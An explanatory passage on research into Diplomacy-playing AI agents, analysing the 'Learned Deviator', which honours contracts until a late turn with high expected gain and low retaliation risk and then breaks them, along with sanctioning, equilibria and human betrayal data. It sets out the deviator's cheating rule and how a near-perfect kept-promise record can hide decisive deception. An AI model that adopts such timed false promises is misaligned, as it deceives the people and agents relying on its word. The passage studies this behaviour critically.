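Conditional Deviators lost to a majority of Sanctioning Agents because they broke contracts for any gain and made enemies early. Kramár and colleagues then built a more patient agent, the Learned Deviator, to find out whether better timing could make cheating worthwhile. It keeps every contract until it reaches a position where it expects a large gain from cheating and its partners have little power to retaliate. From that turn on, it acts as a Conditional Deviator and breaks any contract it expects to gain from breaking.

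Waiting to break an agreement makes sense because a Sanctioning Agent holds a breach against the deviator for the rest of the game. A deviator can abuse each partner's trust only once, so the researchers tried to find the best turn to do it.

### Measuring the gain and the danger

Once a Learned Deviator knows which contracts it has each turn, it calculates two numbers. The first, φ, is the gain from breaking those contracts. A Conditional Deviator also calculates φ and cheats whenever it is above zero, while a Learned Deviator cheats only if φ exceeds a threshold.

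The danger, ψ, is a rough measure of how much a betrayal would cost later:

ψ = min(Q_j, 1 − Q_i − Q_j)

Q_i is the deviator's estimated chance of winning after its best move of any kind. Player j is the contract partner with the highest chance of winning after that move, and Q_j is that chance. 1 − Q_i − Q_j is the combined chance of the other five players.

The formula includes the partner's chance of winning, Q_j, because a player who is likely to win usually has many well-placed units and can use them to retaliate. If even the strongest partner has a low chance, the deviator can cheat with little risk of retaliation.

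ψ is low when the other five players have almost no chance of winning between them, even if the partner is strong. Suppose only France and Germany can still win. Germany must stop France in any case, so France loses little by giving Germany another reason to attack.

The agent needs ψ because its value function evaluates only the board and takes no account of grudges.

In this invented example, France is a Learned Deviator that has a contract with Germany. It breaks the contract only if φ is above 0.05 and ψ is below 0.10.

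| Position | France's chance if it complies | France's chance if it cheats | Germany's chance after that | Other five after that | φ | ψ | France's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-game | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.22 | Keep the contract |
| Late, with Germany as the only serious rival | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 | Break it |
| Late, with Germany nearly beaten | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Break it |

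In the mid-game position, a Conditional Deviator would attack for the gain of 0.06. The Learned Deviator holds back because Germany would still be strong and would spend the rest of the game working against France. It attacks in both late positions.

The formula tends to delay breaches until late in the game. The two quantities it compares add up to 1 − Q_i, so the smaller is at most half of that. Once a deviator has a 0.9 chance of winning, ψ can't exceed 0.05, whoever its partners are. Large gains are also probably rarer early on, when one turn's moves seldom change anyone's chances by much.

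### Two thresholds

Despite its name, the Learned Deviator learned very little. Its neural networks stayed frozen, and it negotiated exactly as a Baseline Negotiator does. The researchers wrote the rule for when it cheats and tuned only the rule's two thresholds. They did this by grid search, trying many combinations of values and keeping the one that won most often. For each combination under each protocol, one Learned Deviator played more than 40,000 games against six Sanctioning Agents. The agents considered half as many candidate moves and simulated replies as in the earlier experiments, presumably to save computation.

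This search is too narrow to find new kinds of betrayal. The agent can't learn to propose contracts that set a partner up for an attack. It also can't learn to cheat Germany while staying loyal to Italy when betraying Italy would also bring a small gain. A more flexible learner might have found a better way to cheat.

The search could settle on never cheating, because an agent with a high enough gain threshold never breaks a contract. It then plays just like the six Sanctioning Agents, which have nobody to punish, so all seven should win equally often. With the best thresholds, the agent won only slightly more often than that.

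| Result | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts the Learned Deviator honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn on which it broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Share of games with a breach that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The table gives advantages as ratios, which can make them look larger than they are. An agent that wins 1.7 percent more often than each of its six opponents wins 14.49 percent of games, compared with an equal share of 14.29 percent. That is about two extra games in a thousand. Under Propose-Choose, the Learned Deviator gains about one extra game in a thousand.

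Even this advantage may be partly luck. Over 40,000 games, a win rate of around 14 percent has a margin of error of roughly 0.34 percentage points, more than the 0.2 points the deviator gained. The best of many combinations also tends to look better than it is, because good luck helps it come out on top. Kramár and colleagues treat the advantage as real, and it may be, but 40,000 games alone are not enough to establish it.

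The evidence that punishment restrains deviators is much stronger. Conditional Deviators easily beat Baseline Negotiators, which never punish broken contracts. Against six Sanctioning Agents, a deviator tuned to beat them gained almost nothing and kept nearly all its contracts.

### Was communication "almost entirely truthful"?

Kramár and colleagues conclude from the share of contracts honoured that communication in these games was "almost entirely truthful". But an agent makes many contracts in a game and may need to break only one to win. If it made 80 in a typical game and broke 0.3 percent of them, it would break about one contract every four games. It could do this by breaking one contract in a quarter of all games, or by breaking several in each of a smaller number if it kept cheating once it had started.

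The Learned Deviator's win rates imply that it broke a contract in at most about 27 percent of games under both Mutual Proposal and Propose-Choose. Under Mutual Proposal, it won about 14.5 percent of all games and 53.1 percent of those in which it broke a contract. Even if all its wins came from games with a breach, those games could make up at most 14.5 / 53.1, or about 27 percent, of the total. The true share is probably well below that, since Kramár and colleagues refer to "the few games" in which the agent broke its agreements.

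The agent would have won many of those games without cheating, because it often waits to cheat until it is already strong. The rarer its betrayals were, the more each one must have helped to produce the two extra wins per thousand games. If the agent cheated in 10 percent of games, cheating raised its chance of winning those games from about 51 to 53 percent. If it cheated in only 1 percent, the rise was from about 32 to 53 percent. Its record would look even more honest in the second case, but each breach would have mattered far more to its victim.

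The percentage also includes contracts that the agent had no reason to break. If France and Germany agree not to attack each other on a turn when neither wanted to, keeping the agreement is no evidence of honesty. A more informative measure would be how often the agent kept a contract when φ was positive, meaning it expected to gain immediately by cheating. A Conditional Deviator would score zero, a Baseline Negotiator would score 100 percent, and the Learned Deviator would fall in between.

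Honesty can mean a record of kept promises or a disposition to keep them. The Learned Deviator's record is almost the same as a Baseline Negotiator's, and the two behave identically in games where the deviator never cheats. But in either of the late positions above, the Baseline Negotiator would keep its contract and the Learned Deviator would break it. A partner that had watched the deviator keep its word for 80 turns would still have no evidence of what it would do in those positions.

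The agent's restraint also depends on its opponents. The researchers tuned it against agents that punish every breach against them, which made cheating a bad choice in most positions. Against Baseline Negotiators, which continue to trust agents that break agreements, the same search would almost certainly have chosen much lower thresholds, because Conditional Deviators did so well against them.

The agent's breaches are also hard to excuse as changes of mind, because each contract covers only the coming turn and no unit moves between the agreement and the orders. The agent learns only which contracts it has obtained, then decides whether to keep them. Whether or not deception requires intent, a contract broken under these conditions is closer to a false promise than to an honest promise abandoned because circumstances changed.

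Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that sanctioning is "not an ironclad defense". They note that deviators have a slight advantage, and that punishing them also hurts the punisher, which could lead agents to stop doing it.

### Why agents might stop punishing

A group of strategies is in equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Kramár and colleagues examined whether Sanctioning Agents would gain by breaking contracts themselves or by giving up punishment. They concluded that a population of these agents is only near an equilibrium, since an agent can gain a little by changing its strategy.

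Going by the reported advantage, if one of seven Sanctioning Agents adopted the Learned Deviator's thresholds, its win rate under Mutual Proposal would rise from 14.29 to about 14.49 percent. This is a weak incentive to break agreements, but a learning agent that follows small improvements could act on it, and so could the other six.

The other temptation is to let someone else punish the cheater. The threat of punishment protects France only until Germany cheats. After that, attacking Germany can't undo the betrayal, and France would do better to pursue its own gains and hope another player attacks Germany.

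These temptations could reinforce each other. While every agent keeps its contracts, nobody has to punish, so being willing to punish is no disadvantage. Once some agents start to cheat, those that punish them do worse than those that have stopped punishing. With fewer punishers, agents gain more by cheating. Bachrach and Kramár warn that such pressures could gradually erode cooperation. This couldn't happen in DeepMind's main experiments, because the Sanctioning Agents' rules were fixed.

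"Near-equilibrium" also depends on which alternatives the researchers considered. A full test would check every possible strategy, including subtler ways to cheat, but Diplomacy is far too large for that. Kramár and colleagues put the size of its game tree, which contains every possible course of play, at about 10^900, compared with 10^123 for chess. The alternatives they tried brought little gain, but a better way to cheat could still exist.

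### How repeated games differ

Cooperation can be fully stable in some simpler games that the same players repeat. One example is the Prisoner's Dilemma from Christoffersen and colleagues, in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability w, and that both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever.

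A player who always cooperates with such a partner can expect a total of −1 / (1 − w). A player who defects now gets 0 in this round and −2 in every later one, for an expected total of −2w / (1 − w). Cooperating is better if

−1 > −2w, which means w > 1/2

Cooperation holds as long as another round is more likely than not. If both players knew which round was the last, they would defect in it. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they would defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

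Punishing a defector also requires no sacrifice in this game. Once a partner has begun to defect forever, a player gets −2 per round by defecting and −3 by cooperating. The victim punishes the defector by doing what is best for itself, so neither player has a reason to abandon the threat. In Diplomacy, a victim who attacks a cheat may have to give up a better move elsewhere.

The power to punish also stays the same in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because every round is identical, but in Diplomacy it changes with the board. A player that has lost most of its units can do little to punish others, and one that is about to win has little to fear from anyone. The Learned Deviator looks for these moments to break a contract. When it does, the game has on average fewer than 20 turns left.

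Even in repeated games, punishing a defection forever, which game theorists call "grim trigger", has the drawback that a player who has already defected has no reason to return to cooperation. The Learned Deviator's rule reflects this, since after its first breach the agent never goes back to keeping contracts for their own sake.

### Playing more than once

Kramár and colleagues suggest having agents play many games of Diplomacy against the same opponents, so that a betrayal at the end of one game could hurt the cheat in the next. In their earlier experiment, a single silent agent among six negotiators probably won only about 6 percent of games under Propose-Choose. A known cheat might do about as badly if nobody would sign contracts with it.

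The agent would then lose 8 percentage points in every future game. The late attack on Germany in the table above gained 12 points, so two games of being shunned would more than outweigh it. Under Mutual Proposal, where an agent that can't negotiate loses less than 5 points per game, it would take three games. Shunning may also be easier to sustain than attacking, because the other players give up only their deals with the cheat. They may still be tempted to make an exception when the cheat offers a good deal.

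Repeated play moves the problem of the last turn to the last game. A player who knows a series is about to end can betray its partners without worrying about the next game, so the number of games should be uncertain or large.

Reputation would let players who have never met a cheat punish it too. Kramár and colleagues mention systems that track an agent's behaviour over many interactions, and indirect reciprocity, in which players help those who have helped others. DeepMind's agents had neither, even within a game, since each reacted only to breaches of its own contracts. The researchers also mention courts, which can make the party that broke a contract compensate the other. A court that reliably did this would remove the gain from cheating even if the victim was unwilling to retaliate.

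### Betrayal and lies among human players

Kramár and colleagues find it striking that the Learned Deviator resembles people, who sometimes keep their promises until a crucial betrayal late in the game. They suggest that the game rewards this strategy because betrayal gains the most when the victim can't respond. But the researchers also built the pattern into the agent, whose rule could produce only a period of loyalty followed by a period of cheating. The search found only that the period of loyalty should be long.

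The evidence about people is also weaker than the comparison suggests. Kramár and colleagues cite *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015), a study of 249 online Diplomacy games with 145,000 messages. It counts two players as friends if they repeatedly support each other's units, and as hostile if they invade each other or help each other's enemies. Friendships were about five times as likely to turn hostile as hostile relationships were to turn friendly. A friendship two seasons old had a 35 percent chance of ending, and pairs who had helped each other for ten or more seasons had a 23 percent chance of betrayal.

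These figures measure how long friendships had lasted, not how far the game had progressed. They fit with some players staying loyal for a long time before betraying a friend, but they don't show that betrayals cluster near the end of the game. If anything, betrayal was less likely in older friendships.

Niculae and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the messages between friends revealed a coming betrayal. In one exchange, Austria thanked Germany warmly for a plan of attack, agreed to follow it, and then invaded Germany. On average, future betrayers wrote more positively and more politely than their victims and made fewer references to future plans. As the betrayal approached, they became even more positive but less polite. These signals were faint, and a model using them predicted whether a friendship would end in betrayal with 57 percent accuracy, compared with 52 percent by chance.

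The victims did no better than chance at foreseeing betrayal because of how the researchers chose their cases. They counted a betrayal only if the victim had still been acting as a friend, so a player who saw the attack coming and struck first would not appear among the victims.

A Learned Deviator negotiates the same way before and after it decides to cheat, so its contracts give no such hints, but its position on the board does. Because the agents share the same networks, France could estimate how much Germany would gain by breaking a proposed contract and refuse to sign if the gain was too large. Wongkamjan and colleagues make a similar calculation when they check human messages for offers that are too good to be true. Sanctioning Agents instead assume that partners will comply and react only after a breach, which is of little use against an agent that waits until they are weak.

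Their human messages come from 12 games collected by Denis Peskov and colleagues in 2020. The players marked their own lies, so the dataset shows which messages they knew to be false, whereas Niculae and colleagues could see only that one friend had attacked another. In one example, Russia told Turkey which way two of its armies would move and asked for support, marking both messages as lies, and Turkey agreed.

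Counting lies per game is the fairer way to compare the players with the Learned Deviator. Every contract is a promise, but many messages contain none, so it would be misleading to compare the share of messages that players marked as lies with the 0.2 or 0.3 percent of contracts that the Learned Deviator broke. The players told 286 lies about moves, which is about 24 per game, or between three and four for each of the seven players. Under Propose-Choose, where an agent can have only one contract per turn, a Learned Deviator that signed one on every turn of a 110-turn game would break an average of 0.33 contracts.

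People therefore seem to have misled one another about their moves roughly ten times as often, although several lies may be part of a single betrayal, as Russia's were. People could also lie in ways that no contract covers, and their opponents weren't programmed to punish every breach.
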